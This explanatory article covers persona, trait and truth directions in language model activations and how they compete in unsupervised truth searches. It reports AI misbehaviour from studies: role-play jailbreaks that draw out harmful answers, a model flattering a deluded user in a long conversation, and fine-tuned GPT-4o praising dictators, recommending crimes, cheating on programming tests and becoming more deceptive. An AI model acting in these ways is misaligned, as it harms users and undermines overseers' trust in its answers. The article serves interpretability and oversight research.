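# Persona and character directions as competitors to truth in searches of language model activations

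## What are persona directions, truth directions and consistency-based searches?

Persona directions are patterns in a language model's internal activity that track which character the model is speaking as, what that character is like, or which statements it would accept. Truth directions are patterns of the same kind that track whether a statement is true. Researchers usually find both by comparing labelled examples. Consistency-based searches look for the truth direction without labels, by finding a pattern that classifies many statements in a logically consistent way. People who work on AI oversight are interested in these searches because they might still work on questions whose answers no human knows.

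A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Predicting text well requires predicting what a particular author, narrator or speaker would write or say next, and a model that can do this can play characters on request. Developers then train it further to play mainly one character, a helpful AI assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this further training ties the model only loosely to the assistant. The word "persona" covers all of these characters, including the assistant, although *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reserves it for those with a stable profile that could be recognised in another conversation.

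Suppose a user asks a model to speak as Charles Darwin in 1882, and the conversation turns to the luminiferous aether, the medium that physicists of the time believed light waves travelled through. The model, in character, affirms that the aether exists, though physics has since dropped the idea. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) give this example in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, where they tested whether such role-play changes what the model internally represents as true.

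### Activations, directions and ways of finding them

Each token of text passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model produces a list of numbers for that token, called its activation. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers with 4,096 numbers in each activation (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*). For the full stop after "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", it produces 32 activations. Anything the model has computed about the sentence by then must be in those activations or in the ones for earlier tokens.

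A list of 4,096 numbers is also an arrow, or vector, in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is another arrow in that space, and the projection of an activation onto it measures how far the activation extends that way. Computing it means scaling the direction to length one, multiplying the two lists entry by entry, and adding up the products. In three dimensions, for example, the activation (2, 1, 5) has a projection of 2.0 onto the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation (−1, −2, 5) has a projection of −2.2. If the direction tracked Victorian prose, a page of Darwin would have a high projection and a text message a low one. Researchers have observed that many concepts line up with a single direction, though nothing guarantees that a given concept will. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trace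 this observation back to earlier work on vectors for single words.

The simplest way to find a direction is the difference in means. Researchers collect activations from texts that have some property and from texts that lack it, average each group, and subtract:

$$v = \mu^{+} - \mu^{-}$$

For Darwin, $\mu^{+}$ would be the average activation over answers the model gives as Darwin, and $\mu^{-}$ the average over its answers to the same questions as the assistant. Subtracting $\mu^{-}$ from $\mu^{+}$ removes what the two groups of answers share, such as topic and grammar, but keeps whatever differs between them, including unintended differences such as more frequent semicolons. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) applies this method with one prompt that asks the model to respond like a strategic planner and another that forbids planning.

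Researchers can also find a direction by training a linear probe, a small classifier, on labelled activations. The probe multiplies an activation $h$ by a list of weights $w$, which form the direction, and sums the products. It then converts the total into a probability, $p = \sigma(w \cdot h)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A truth probe that gives the aether sentence a probability of 0.1 has classed it as probably false.

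Researchers steer a model by changing its activations while it runs. They add a multiple of a direction to the activation, $h \rightarrow h + \alpha v$, or remove the direction, and observe how the output changes. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), the strength $\alpha$ ranges from 0.5 to 2.5, with 0 as the baseline. Adding the Darwin direction to a model with no instructions about Darwin should make its answers more like his, and subtracting it should pull the model out of character.

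A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, while successful steering is evidence that the model uses it. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that two truth directions that classified statements about equally well differed widely in their steering effect. They found the directions using statements about cities, then added them to LLaMA-2-13B's activations on false statements about Spanish vocabulary. They scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (the model labels the false statements true as confidently as it does true ones). The difference-in-means direction scored 0.85, and the direction from a logistic-regression probe scored 0.33. They argue that the probe tilts its weights to avoid interference from other features, which improves classification but moves its direction away from the one the model uses. The gap was smaller in the larger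 LLaMA-2-70B, where difference-in-means scored 0.81 and logistic regression 0.61.

All of these methods start from a property that somebody has thought of, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts on which it is active. For example, one feature might be active on Victorian natural history and almost nowhere else. Each feature has its own direction, which researchers can use to steer the model. Lampinen and colleagues caution that the method assumes a feature keeps its meaning throughout a context, and their experiments give some reason to doubt this.

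### What "persona direction" can mean

Researchers use the phrase, and near relatives of it, for things that behave quite differently.

A direction in a language model's activations can track which character the model is speaking as. Lu and colleagues call such directions role vectors and built them for 275 characters, including a jester, an oracle and a hive. Activations would project strongly onto a role vector for Darwin whenever the model spoke as Darwin, on any subject.

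A trait direction tracks a characteristic of the speaker, such as being evil, sycophantic or methodical. Lu and colleagues repeated their procedure with 240 traits. Darwin is methodical, but so are many other characters, and the direction for that trait would respond to all of them.

A stance feature tracks whether a given character would endorse a given statement. For example, Darwin's stance feature would be high for "The aether exists" and low for "Each species was created separately."

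The table sets out what one would expect from each while a model speaks as Darwin and considers four statements.

| Statement | Role vector (Darwin) | Trait direction (methodical) | Stance feature (Darwin endorses it) | Truth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The luminiferous aether transmits light waves. | high | high | yes | false |
| Species change through natural selection. | high | high | yes | true |
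| Each species was created separately and never changes. | high | high | no | false |
| Light needs no medium to travel through. | high | high | no | true |

The role vector and the trait direction give the same reading in every row, so nobody would mistake either for a judgement about the statements. The stance feature does sort statements into two groups, as the truth direction does, and only statements on which Darwin was wrong can distinguish it from the truth direction. Traits can matter indirectly, since a sycophantic character endorses whatever the user has just asserted, but even then the stance, not the trait, would compete with truth.

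Experimental evidence supports the claim that models contain stance features. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave Mistral-7B-Instruct short stories about characters who do or do not witness some change. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk while she is busy elsewhere. Noor still believes that the pitcher contains oat milk, which is now false. The researchers trained one set of linear probes to predict the facts and another to predict the character's belief, using activations from the model's attention heads (the parts of each layer that carry information from one token to another). The probes could predict the facts from many heads. They could not predict the character's belief from most heads, but they did so with over 80 per cent accuracy from a group in the middle layers.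 Some heads could be used to predict both.

Steering also affected the model's answers. When Zhu and colleagues pushed activations towards the combination "the character believes it and it is false", accuracy rose from 33 to 66 per cent on questions about mistaken characters but fell from 95 to 85 per cent on questions about well-informed ones. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that probes can also detect a character's beliefs in a model that takes video as input. Noor, however, is a character in a story given to the model, and her error follows from one event in that story, whereas Darwin is the speaker and his errors come from what the model has learnt about a whole period. The two cases probably have something in common, but the milk pitcher example does not show whether they do.

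### Truth directions and how far they carry

A truth direction is a direction along which a model's activations for true and false statements separate. To find one, researchers feed the model statements they know to be true or false and record the activations, usually at the last token, because the model has processed the whole statement by then. They then take the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements, or train a probe to tell the two apart.

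The early work dates from 2022 and 2023. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a small neural network on activations from true and false statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth, a design that *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes in detail. The network classified unseen statements well, but did poorly when other researchers added the word "not" to them. Marks and Tegmark suggested an explanation. In a true sentence such as "The city of Beijing is in China", the two place names often occur together, so a probe trained only on sentences of this kind may have learnt to detect association instead of truth. Adding "not" makes the sentence false, but Beijing and China are still closely associated.

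They addressed this by training on statements together with their opposites, so that association no longer predicted the label. In the two larger models they studied, a linear probe trained this way on number comparisons alone classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with over 95 per cent accuracy. Results also depend on the layer. Poulis and colleagues found that in layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on plain statements classified almost all negated statements the wrong way round, and that this problem disappeared in the middle layers.

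It is less obvious why a next-token predictor should represent truth at all. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes one possible cause: true statements tend to occur alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside other false ones, so tracking whether the preceding text is true helps a model predict what comes next. The paper reproduces the effect in a one-layer toy model.

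Researchers still disagree about how well such directions carry over to new contexts. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with five types of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical). A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others, but these probes failed on sycophantic lies. To collect such lies, the researchers asked the model a science question, asked it again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer, and kept the cases in which the model switched. The probes scored about 0.55 on these cases, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe trained on all the sets together did well on every one, so a more general direction exists. A researcher who trained only on ordinary facts would have missed it and ended up with a probe that failed on sycophantic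 lies.

Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that they used simple, uncontroversial statements, for which the truth and what people commonly believe are the same. Their labels therefore cannot separate the two, which is an important limit for work on personas.

### Why search without labels?

If a panel of physicists in 1882 had labelled statements to train a truth probe, they would have marked "The aether exists" as true. The probe would have learned to detect what physicists believed in 1882. More data from the same panel would not have helped, because the error was in the labels.

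*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) addresses the modern version of this problem. Models that imitate human text reproduce human misconceptions, and models that learn from human ratings can learn to produce errors the raters miss. As models take on harder work, questions such as whether a very long program contains a hidden flaw should become more common. People have no labels for some of these questions, and for others some of the labels are wrong and people don't know which.

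Burns and colleagues proposed using the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, whether or not anyone knows which. They built contrast pairs that give the same question opposite answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the model's activations for each text. They then subtracted the average over all "Yes" texts from each "Yes" activation, and the average over all "No" texts from each "No" activation, because the difference between the two words would otherwise outweigh all other differences. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), trains a probe to give the two answers confident probabilities that sum to one, without labels showing which answer is correct.

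Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer, and 83.7 per cent for a probe trained with labels. In one model, a run of wrong answers at the start of the prompt lowered the accuracy of the model's own answers from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent but did not lower that of CCS. Other consistency-based searches include methods that look for answers that predict one another. All of these searches, including CCS, rely on the assumption that few features of a model other than truth will pass the test.

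A character's opinions can be consistent too. A model playing Darwin will say that the aether exists, reject the claim that it doesn't, and answer other questions about the physics of his day just as consistently. A search that checks only for consistency may therefore find Darwin's opinions instead of the truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), expect this problem to persist in the unsupervised methods that follow CCS.

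## How are persona directions found, and how strongly do they drive behaviour?

Most work on trait directions follows a method that Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues published in 2025 in *Persona Vectors*. The method is a form of the difference in means, and researchers can try it on almost any trait because it starts from only a short description. Language models write the prompts, answer them and grade the answers. Chen and colleagues used it mainly on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (inventing facts), three traits that developers want to keep out of an assistant.

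### The recipe

To find a direction for evil, researchers first ask a capable language model to write pairs of system prompts, the instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation begins. One prompt in each pair asks for the trait and the other for its opposite. In a pair from *Steering at the Source* (2026), one prompt asks for evil intentions and malice, and the other asks for ethical answers that serve human wellbeing. The same model also writes questions that might bring out the trait without mentioning it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neighbour's lost wallet containing a lot of cash, where an evil answer is to keep the cash and return the wallet empty.

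The model under study then answers every question under every prompt, and another language model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait. Researchers keep only the answers that fit their prompts. When Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) rebuilt the recipe for *Neural Transparency*, an answer to a prompt asking for the trait had to score above 50, and an answer to the opposite prompt below 50. For every answer that passes, researchers record the activations at layer $\ell$ and average them over all the tokens of the answer. They then take the difference in means between the answers that show the trait (+) and those that show its opposite (−):

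$$v_\ell = \bar{h}^{+}_\ell - \bar{h}^{-}_\ell$$

The result is one vector per layer, and researchers must choose which to use. Chen and colleagues found that middle to late layers steer best, and later studies have mostly used those layers. The procedure needs little data. Moskvoretskii and colleagues generated 100 answers per persona by asking 20 questions with each of five phrasings of the instruction.

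To steer, they add a scaled copy of the vector while the model is writing:

$$h_\ell \rightarrow h_\ell + c\,\mu_\ell\,\frac{v_\ell}{\lVert v_\ell \rVert}$$

Dividing $v_\ell$ by its length gives a vector of length one, and $\mu_\ell$ is the average length of an activation at that layer. A coefficient $c$ of 0.1 therefore adds a vector one tenth as long as a typical activation. Moskvoretskii and colleagues added the scaling by $\mu_\ell$ themselves, which lets them compare steering across models whose activations differ in size.

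The recipe has two weaknesses. One language model writes the prompts and another decides which answers count, so the vector tracks what the judge model labels as evil. And a prompt that asks for malice as well as evil intentions changes an answer's tone along with its aims, and the subtraction keeps both differences. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) tries to limit the problem by using 200 pairs of sentences for each trait, matched in length, topic and syntax. This controls for grammar and subject, but sentences that express a trait will still tend to use different words from sentences that express its opposite.

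### Reading a trait before the model answers

If a direction tracks a trait, a high projection onto it should be a warning sign of the behaviour. Chen and colleagues proposed this use, and Lu and colleagues credit them with showing that persona vectors can also detect changes in behaviour caused by fine-tuning. For example, a developer could compare a model's average projection onto the evil direction before and after training on new data, and look more closely if it has risen.

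Karny and colleagues wanted to let people who design their own chatbots preview how those chatbots would behave. They extracted vectors for eight traits from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model, then projected the activation at the last token of the system prompt onto each vector, before the chatbot had written anything. To test the projections, they had another model write 25 system prompts per trait, five at each of five levels of strength. They used $R^2$ to measure how much of the variation in the projection was explained by the requested level, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

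| Trait | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Empathy, sociality, formality, funniness, toxicity | 0.73 to 0.90 |
| Sycophancy, encouragement | 0.56 to 0.57 |
| Hallucination | 0.34 |

These figures are less impressive than they look, because they compare the projection with the level the prompt requested rather than with the chatbot's subsequent behaviour. Karny and colleagues also chose the layer that gave the best average result on these same prompts, which inflates the figures. They also found that shorter prompts produced larger scores than longer ones with the same meaning, so the projection reflects prompt length as well as personality.

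Sycophancy and hallucination, the two listed traits most closely connected to truth, are among the three that the vectors measure least well. Karny and colleagues suggest that hallucination is hard to produce on request, so the method has poor examples to average. They suggest that safety training may also interfere, because a model that refuses to play a part gives no usable answers.

### When the directions form

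Moskvoretskii and colleagues asked whether trait directions come from the training that turns a model into an assistant or from pretraining, the earlier stage in which it only learns to predict text. They extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from 17 saved copies of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers released copies from many points in its training. A model in pretraining does not follow system prompts, so they replaced the instruction with a description of a character named Alex, who means to cause harm, and asked what Alex would do with the wallet.

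Usable vectors appeared after about 0.22 per cent of pretraining. They may have existed sooner, because the extraction method cannot work until the model writes coherent sentences. The evil vector reached its full steering effect early, by about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector had barely emerged by the end. Vectors from early checkpoints also steered the finished assistant, despite months of computation and several rounds of further training in between. The same broad pattern appeared in a second model, Apertus-8B.

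The early vectors worked even though they did not point the same way as the late ones. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. The earliest vectors had a similarity of about 0.3 to the final ones, an angle of more than 70 degrees. That is still far above chance, because two random vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost exactly at right angles.

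*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found a similar effect for sycophancy. The researchers steered Gemma and Qwen models with vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, that were not built to target sycophancy. The best of these vectors reduced sycophancy 68 per cent as much as a purpose-built vector in Gemma and 98 per cent as much in Qwen, although their cosine similarity to that vector was low. The sceptic and judge vectors introduced no errors on a small check of 16 facts. The researchers had to retune the steering strength for each task.

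More than one direction can change the same behaviour. If a researcher extracts a vector that makes a model more or less sycophantic, they cannot conclude that the model represents sycophancy only along that direction.

### A space of 275 roles

Chen and colleagues studied one trait at a time. Lu and colleagues studied how a large number of characters are arranged relative to one another, and where the assistant sits among them. They used three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

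For each of their 275 roles, they wrote five system prompts and asked the model the same 240 questions under each, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 answers per role. A judge model sorted the answers by whether the model played the role fully, played it while admitting to being an AI, or did not play it at all. They averaged the activations over a role's answers to get its role vector. Unlike a trait vector, a role vector is computed without subtracting activations for an opposite. A role could have separate vectors for full and partial role-play, so each model ended up with between 377 and 463 vectors.

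They used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the main differences among so many vectors. PCA first subtracts the overall average, leaving only the differences between roles. It then finds the direction along which the roles are most spread out, called the first principal component. The second component is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Each component accounts for a share of the total variance, the usual measure of spread.

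For example, four roles in a two-dimensional space might lie at (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). Their average is (0, 0). The variance is 9 along the horizontal axis and 1 along the vertical axis, so the first principal component is horizontal and accounts for 90 per cent of the total. Most of the difference between the roles is therefore in their horizontal positions.

The real role vectors have thousands of dimensions, but a few components accounted for most of their variance too. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with their 240 traits, using Chen and colleagues' contrasting prompts.

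| Model | Role vectors | Components that carry 70% of variance, roles | Components that carry 70% of variance, traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 7 |

If four dimensions hold most of the differences among 240 trait vectors, many of those vectors must point in similar directions, so pushing a model towards one trait will also push it towards others. In Gemma and Qwen, for example, calm, methodical and conscientious are at one end of the first trait component, and edgy and mercurial are at the other.

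Lu and colleagues chose roles that were as different as possible, including ghosts and leviathans, and put the same questions to all of them. They then averaged over hundreds of answers, which removed most of the variation in subject matter before the analysis. The 70 per cent is a share of the variation that remained, so the table does not show that persona accounts for most of what goes on in a model's activations. If they had taken a single character and averaged its answers by topic, the leading components would presumably have been about topics.

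Lu and colleagues also measured the components of persona space on 18,777 assistant replies from ordinary chats. The components accounted for 19.4 to 33.6 per cent of the variance, depending on the model, and Lu and colleagues suppose that most of the rest reflects the content and syntax of the replies. The components' share is still large, but some of it may not reflect persona. An answer about code and an answer about grief differ in subject and vocabulary as well as in the speaker's manner, and all of these could move an activation along the same component.

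The first component is the most similar across the three models. It runs from roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant to roles such as bard, ghost and trickster, and Lu and colleagues found that the roles' positions along it correlate above 0.92 between every pair of models. On the second component, Qwen and Llama correlate at 0.89, and in both it runs roughly from collective beings such as a hive or a swarm to individuals such as a teenager. Gemma's second component runs from informal to systematic roles and correlates with theirs at less than 0.61. On the third, the correlation between Qwen and Llama drops to 0.56, and Gemma's third component is almost unrelated to either of theirs.

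Gemma 2 27B is also available as a base model, which has only been through pretraining. Lu and colleagues fed it the role-play answers that the assistant version had written and repeated the analysis. The top three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 to those of the assistant version. This fits the finding that trait vectors form early in OLMo's pretraining, but it is a weaker test because the base model was given another model's role-play and did not have to produce its own. It still shows that a model with no assistant training already distinguishes these characters along much the same directions.

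### The Assistant Axis

When the three models answered as themselves, their average activation lay 0.03 from one end of the first component, on a scale where 0 and 1 mark the most extreme roles. On the next nine components, it lay well inside the range. The largest difference among the characters a model can play therefore seems to be how much they resemble its default character.

Lu and colleagues defined a separate direction for this, which they call the Assistant Axis. They took the model's average activation when answering as itself and subtracted the average for all the fully played roles. This direction is close to the first component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. They prefer it because the first component isn't guaranteed to have this meaning in every model.

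Steering along the axis changed who the models claimed to be. The researchers gave each model a role close to its usual one, such as a debugger, and asked for its name. Without steering, Qwen said it was Qwen, a large language model. When steered away from the assistant, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with more than a decade of experience. Under stronger steering, it claimed to be C-17, a coder who prays to the god of the code. Llama and Gemma also wrote mystical, poetic prose under strong steering, whatever the role. Steering along the axis evidently changes writing style as well as identity, so a researcher who saw only the projection could not tell which had changed.

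Lu and colleagues steered two base models, which have no assistant character, along the same axis while they completed sentences such as "My job is to". Steering towards the assistant end produced more completions in which the speaker was a therapist or consultant, and fewer in which the speaker had a religious purpose. The assistant appears to draw on helpful human characters that the model had already learnt from its training text.

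The axis is of practical interest because steering along it can reduce harmful behaviour. Some jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) work by assigning the model a character who would comply, such as an extremist or a broker who deals in inside information. Across the three models, these prompts produced harmful answers 65.3 to 88.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent for the same questions without the assigned character. Steering towards the assistant lowered the rate substantially, and the models mostly gave a harmless answer instead of refusing.

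Models can also leave the assistant's usual range without any such prompt. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The projection onto the axis stayed high during coding and writing help but fell steadily in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. The latest user message predicted the next reply's position on the axis well ($R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77) but hardly predicted the change from the previous reply ($R^2$ of 0.10), which suggests that the model responds mostly to what the user has just written. In one conversation with Qwen, a simulated user became convinced of having discovered a new kind of mind. The model was by then far from the assistant end of the axis, and it called the user a pioneer.

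In a further test on Qwen, the researchers had the model answer an innocent question in one of the 275 roles and then asked it a harmful one. The projection onto the axis in the first turn correlated with the rate of harmful answers in the second at between 0.39 and 0.52, so it accounts for about 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. The rate also depends heavily on which character has replaced the assistant. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

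To keep a model within its normal range, Lu and colleagues set a floor under the projection, a method they call activation capping:

$$h \rightarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $v$ is the axis, scaled to length one, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is the projection of the activation onto it, and $\tau$ is the floor. If $\tau$ is 3, an activation with a projection of 5 stays as it is, because the smaller of 5 − 3 and 0 is 0. For a projection of 1, the smaller value is −2, and subtracting −2 times $v$ raises the projection to exactly 3. Capping changes only activations below the floor, whereas ordinary steering changes all of them.

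Capping cut harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent when the researchers set the floor at the 25th percentile of projections in their role-play data and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Scores on four tests of general ability did not fall overall. The researchers chose these settings because they performed best among many combinations of layers and floors on the same kinds of test, so the benefit might be smaller on a fresh set of jailbreaks. When they replayed the conversation about the new kind of mind with the cap in place, Qwen hedged and no longer encouraged the user. All of these results come from three open models, none of which is a frontier model or uses extended reasoning. Language models acted as both users and judges. A human check of 200 harmfulness ratings agreed with the judge 91.6 per cent of the time.

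### Altruism, forgiveness and money

A judge model's grades don't show whether steering changes what a model does or only how it talks, but games with money do. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) used Chen and colleagues' method to build an altruism vector in Qwen 2.5-7B, and had the model play six standard economics games. In the Dictator Game, for instance, the player receives 100 dollars and decides how much to give to someone who has no say.

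The steering vector had a large effect on the model's decision. The model gave 15 dollars on average without steering and as much as 55 dollars with a steering coefficient of 3. Its stated reasons also changed. The word "utility" appeared about 1.5 times per answer when Sun and Zhang steered away from altruism and almost never when they steered towards it.

Steering away from altruism worked much less well. A mild push made the model slightly more selfish, but beyond a coefficient of −2 it began to offer more money again in two of the games. Chen and colleagues had also found it easier to steer towards a trait than away from it. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may have its own direction in the model rather than being the reverse of altruism. If so, methods that reverse the direction for one end of a trait to get the other, as *Persona Non Grata* does for low conscientiousness, rely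 on an assumption that can fail. With large coefficients of either sign, the model's stated reasoning stopped matching its choices, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

Sun and Zhang tested steering towards forgiveness in the Trust Game, where one player sends money, the amount triples, and the other player decides how much to return. They told the model that its partner had betrayed it before. As they steered it more strongly towards forgiveness, the judge rated its answers as more forgiving, but the model sent less money. At high coefficients, it wrote at length about rebuilding confidence and then sent only about 30 dollars. The unsteered model expressed sympathy for its partner's difficulties and invested more readily.

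Sun and Zhang used the same judge, GPT-4.1-mini, to select the answers from which they built the vector and to rate the steered answers. If the judge gives high scores to forgiving language, the method will find a direction for forgiving language, and the judge's ratings will then confirm that steering works. Sun and Zhang acknowledge this circularity. Most studies in this area share it, and several also use GPT-4.1-mini. The Dictator Game avoids it because the results are dollar amounts, and the difference between $55 and $15 doesn't depend on a judge.

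Sun and Zhang also built vectors for the model's expectations of other players. These shifted its predictions about a partner's generosity more than the altruism vector did, and more reliably in the intended direction. The model seems to represent its own generosity at least partly separately from another player's. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues found that some attention heads track a character's beliefs and others track the facts.

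### Big Five traits

Psychologists often describe personality by five broad traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (or its reverse, emotional stability). Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, looked for these traits in Llama 3.3 70B. They had the model fill in a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. One item asked whether the character feels little concern for others. The model disagreed when answering as Tony Soprano, citing his loyalty to his family, and strongly agreed when answering as Logan Roy, the patriarch of *Succession*.

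This gave every character a graded score on each trait, whereas Chen and colleagues' method has only two poles. Frising and Balcells then had the model answer ten everyday questions in character, recorded its activations, and used linear regression to find the direction that best predicted the scores. The directions for different traits overlapped little. They also separated adjectives that go with a trait from adjectives that go against it, even though the researchers had not used those adjectives to find the directions.

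The directions were less reliable for steering. When the model had to pick five of ten statements that described it, steering along the extraversion direction shifted its choices from "I have little to say" towards "I am the life of the party". In open-ended writing the effect was limited, and other information in the prompt could easily override it. This may be partly because the directions came from regression, since Marks and Tegmark's truth directions also steered less well when they came from a trained probe.

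Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, used persona vectors to measure personality instead of changing it. Questionnaires give unstable results on language models, because rewording an item can move the score a long way. Ma and colleagues therefore locate the model's neutral behaviour on the line between its two extremes. If $v_p$ runs from the low pole to the high pole and $v_n$ from the low pole to the neutral activation, the position is

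$$k = \frac{\langle v_n, v_p\rangle}{\langle v_p, v_p\rangle}$$

and the score is $s_{\text{neg}} + k\,(s_{\text{pos}} - s_{\text{neg}})$, where the two $s$ values are a judge's average grades for the extremes. With grades of 10 and 90 and a neutral position 0.4 of the way along, the model would score 42.

The scores became steadier. For the extraversion of Qwen-2.5-7B, rewording produced a standard deviation of 2.5 points with this method, compared with 10.5 and 12.8 for two questionnaires and 15.3 for graded free answers. But the average scores also differed, at 42.9 with this method, 47.5 and 66.7 with the questionnaires, and 58.8 with the free answers, and nothing in the experiment shows which is right. Ma and colleagues also note that the neutral activation may not lie on the line, and that their trait directions can be correlated, so that a shift in one trait moves the others.

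Besides regression, Frising and Balcells used singular-value decomposition, a close relative of PCA that finds the directions of greatest variance without using trait scores. At the last token of the prompt, these directions were almost at right angles to the trait directions, and they were similar whichever trait was being studied. The variance there was mostly about something other than personality, which fits poorly with the view that persona is the main source of variation.

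The two results can both be correct. Lu and colleagues averaged each role over hundreds of answers and subtracted the overall mean, which left mostly the differences between characters. Frising and Balcells used only ten questions, and some of them, such as a request to name the primary colours, leave little room for personality. The decomposition also does not remove the mean unless researchers do so first, and its leading direction would otherwise largely reflect what all the characters have in common. Whichever explanation is right, Frising and Balcells studied one of Lu and colleagues' three models, so the difference must come from the texts and how the researchers processed them. A search without labels depends on how much a persona direction stands out in a set of activations, which is therefore a separate matter from how strongly the direction can affect the model's behaviour.

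## What part do persona features play in emergent misalignment?

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad answer can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in conversations that were not about programming. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), it gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 per cent of the time on 48 preregistered questions. In a control, the researchers kept the flawed code but had the user ask for it for a security course, and most of the effect disappeared.

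The code was nearly the same in both cases, so the difference in results probably comes from what the code implies about its writer. Someone who gives a stranger insecure code without a warning is careless or malicious, while someone who writes it for a class is neither. If a model has learnt from its training text that malicious writers tend to be malicious about everything, learning to write code like one could change its answers on every subject.

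### What changed inside GPT-4o

If this explanation is right, features for unpleasant characters should become more active during fine-tuning. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for such features in GPT-4o and described them in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*.

Insecure code is only one of many triggers of emergent misalignment. The researchers had GPT-4o write questions in eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance, together with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer made the model broadly misaligned, and the subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment. When a user asked a model trained on bad car advice for ten ways to make money quickly, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong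 answers had a similar effect, even though a reward is a single number and gives the model no text to imitate. In their written reasoning, some of the resulting models mentioned a "bad boy" persona or DAN, a character from a well-known jailbreak.

To find out what had changed, Wang and colleagues used an SAE with 2.1 million features, which they had trained on GPT-4o's activations for pretraining text. They ran the model before and after fine-tuning on 44 prompts that tend to draw out misaligned answers, and computed the increase in each feature's average activation:

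$$\Delta_i = \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{a}_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

They ranked the features by this increase, averaged over nine misaligned models, and steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90 per cent of answers coherent, and read the texts that activated each one most strongly.

The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues named the toxic persona feature, ranked tenth by how much it rose during fine-tuning. In pretraining text it is most active on speech by morally questionable characters, such as wartime pilots joking about the mansions they had fired at. In chat data it is active on jailbreaks that give the model a character to play. Steering GPT-4o towards the feature produced malicious answers in the manner of a comic villain, and steering misaligned models away from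 it made them less misaligned. None of the nine features ranked above it was among the final ten, so the size of a feature's change is a poor guide to its effect on behaviour.

The increase in this one feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the domains they studied. The feature was already clearly more active when 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared only when about 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad. The feature also became more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learnt to cheat on programming tests. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but had become more deceptive on others.

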